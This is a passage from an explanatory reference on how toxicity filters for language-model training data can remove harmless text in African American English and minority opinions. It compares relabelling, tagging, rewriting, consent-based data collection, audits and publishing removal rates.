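Relabelling worked best, but it removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. Training on the hardest third reduced false alarms on AAE but did not narrow the relative gap between authors. Correcting one mistake can make another worse. When Zhou and colleagues used a second model to reduce the classifier's reliance on swear words, false alarms on tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but those on harmless identity mentions rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, and the classifier performed worse overall.

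Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic relabelling in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and could add toxic language of its own. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. The paper recommends recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead. This is feasible for a dataset of that size, since three speakers could each rate all 8,260 tweets in about 200 hours of combined work, at 30 seconds per tweet.

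The speakers should also relabel the test data. Otherwise, a classifier that has stopped making the old raters' mistakes will get a lower score for it. Switching to a newer model, such as the large Qwen3Guard, may also reduce false alarms.

### Tag toxic text so that the model can learn from it

A developer can also keep toxic text and mark it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used Detoxify to score every sentence in 1.95 million documents and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and the researchers then had it generate text starting from the "good" marker.

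The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its language ability remained about the same. Deleting toxic documents worked almost as well. Using the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google used a similar method for part of the training data of PaLM 2, a much larger model, but *Dolma* notes that Google didn't publish enough detail for others to repeat it.

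Tagging texts instead of deleting them does more to preserve a model's ability to understand a minority view than to preserve how often the model expresses it. Suppose a filter would cut the view's share of the texts on a subject from 20% to 17.3%. If the developer uses the same classifier to tag texts instead, a model that learns the tags perfectly and writes only "good" text will express the view 17.3% of the time, the same share as with deletion. But the model could still follow an argument for the view, and a developer who discovered the mistake could stop asking for "good" text. The tagged models' output also had a less varied vocabulary, which is a reason to check whether they still produce rare kinds of text.

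### Rewrite toxic text only if the opinion survives

Maini and colleagues tested rewriting along with several other additions. Llama 3.1 rewrote moderately unsafe pages as educational text, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The most unsafe pages first became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then moral lessons. The first two rows of the table are alternatives, and each later row adds something to the row above it.

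| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| + refusals | 25.1% |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% |
| + tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

These results are good evidence that rewriting is safer than deleting everything doubtful, but they don't show whether rewriting preserves opinions, or even facts. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and explained that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent gently tells a child about racism. The part of the rewrite printed in the paper leaves out the place, the year, the souvenir trade and the fact that the victims were Black.

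Rewriting can reverse an opinion. Arnett and colleagues attach a content warning to moderately toxic texts and have Llama 3.1 rewrite texts with a total toxicity score of 7 or more. When a text was entirely prejudiced, the model rewrote all of it to oppose prejudice. A developer may welcome this for hateful texts, but if a classifier mistakes an unpopular opinion for hate, reversing it does more harm than deleting it, because the text now supports the opposing view. Arnett and colleagues don't test a model trained on the resulting data.

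Adding a content warning is safer for minority views than rewriting the text, because it leaves the author's words intact. Developers who rewrite texts should have people check a sample to see whether each text still takes the same position. They should also check whether the dialect has changed, since a language model may turn African American English into standard English even when told to preserve the style.

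### Add text with the community's consent

Developers can make up for some losses by adding text from other sources. To replace AAE that a filter removed, for example, interviews with speakers would be better than more song lyrics.

*Dolma* mentions three ways of giving people a say in the use of their data: stewardship that represents data owners' interests, data trusts and licences. In 2024 it said that no leading model had been trained on data collected in these ways, and that relying on them would make the corpus less representative of what other developers use. Dolma's developers planned tools for people to request removal, but people would have to find out for themselves that their text was included. Asking permission first matters most for small communities and unpopular opinions, where a few details can identify the author. It has to happen before training, because deleting a text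 from a corpus doesn't remove it from models already trained on it.

### Audit the filter before releasing the corpus

Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier for dialect bias by comparing Reddit communities that each had more than 50,000 unfiltered comments, using a range of thresholds. Their method is a useful starting point, but they had to assume that real toxicity was about equal across communities.

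The check's biggest omission is African American English (AAE), which would have taken little work to add. Dolma's developers already used a set of AAE and White-aligned tweets to measure how well their models predicted different kinds of text. They could have run the toxicity classifier on the same tweets, had people identify the harmless ones, and reported the share of harmless tweets in each group that the classifier would keep.

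The check also didn't cover Dolma's other rules for Reddit, one of which may matter more for minority views. The developers dropped comments with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below three, partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to provoke emotional arguments. But people also downvote opinions they dislike, so this rule could remove an unpopular view even if someone expressed it politely. An audit should compare the views expressed in comments above and below the cutoff.

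### Commission text for views that nobody wrote down

Relabelling, debiasing, tagging and rewriting work only on published text, so they can't recover opinions that people kept to themselves. Adding text from an under-represented group doesn't necessarily help either, because its members may have stayed silent on the same subject in that text too.

Surveys can show how many people hold the view, and interviews can record their reasons. To get full arguments, developers can pay people who hold the view to write essays, and let them stay anonymous. A language model could produce such essays more cheaply, but they would be guesses at arguments that may be missing from its training data.

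In the invented example at the start of this reference, 20% of people held a view that appeared in only 8.3% of the texts. Raising its share to 20% would take about 15 new texts for every 100 already in the corpus, which is impractical for a subject with millions of pages. A few hundred good essays would still give the model arguments to learn, even if the view remained rare. The developer should label these essays as commissioned so that nobody mistakes them for evidence of what people post.

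### Publish enough for others to check

Maini and colleagues propose a report card for every new corpus, showing how many documents received each safety score and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. This tells readers how much harmful text remains, but not how much harmless text the filter removed. A developer should also publish:

- **Removal rates** at each filtering step, by dialect, by identity mention and by position on a few disputed questions, with the number of documents behind each rate.
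- **A random sample of removed text** that people have checked by hand, with the share they judged harmless and the raters' instructions. Speakers of the dialect should check the dialect text.
- **The unfiltered version**, or the removed documents as a separate set. If privacy or the law prevents this, the developer can publish counts by score, website and topic, and give auditors controlled access to the text.
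- **The filter itself**, including the exact word list or classifier version, the threshold, the unit removed and the order of the steps. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, naming it will no longer be enough for anyone to repeat the filtering.
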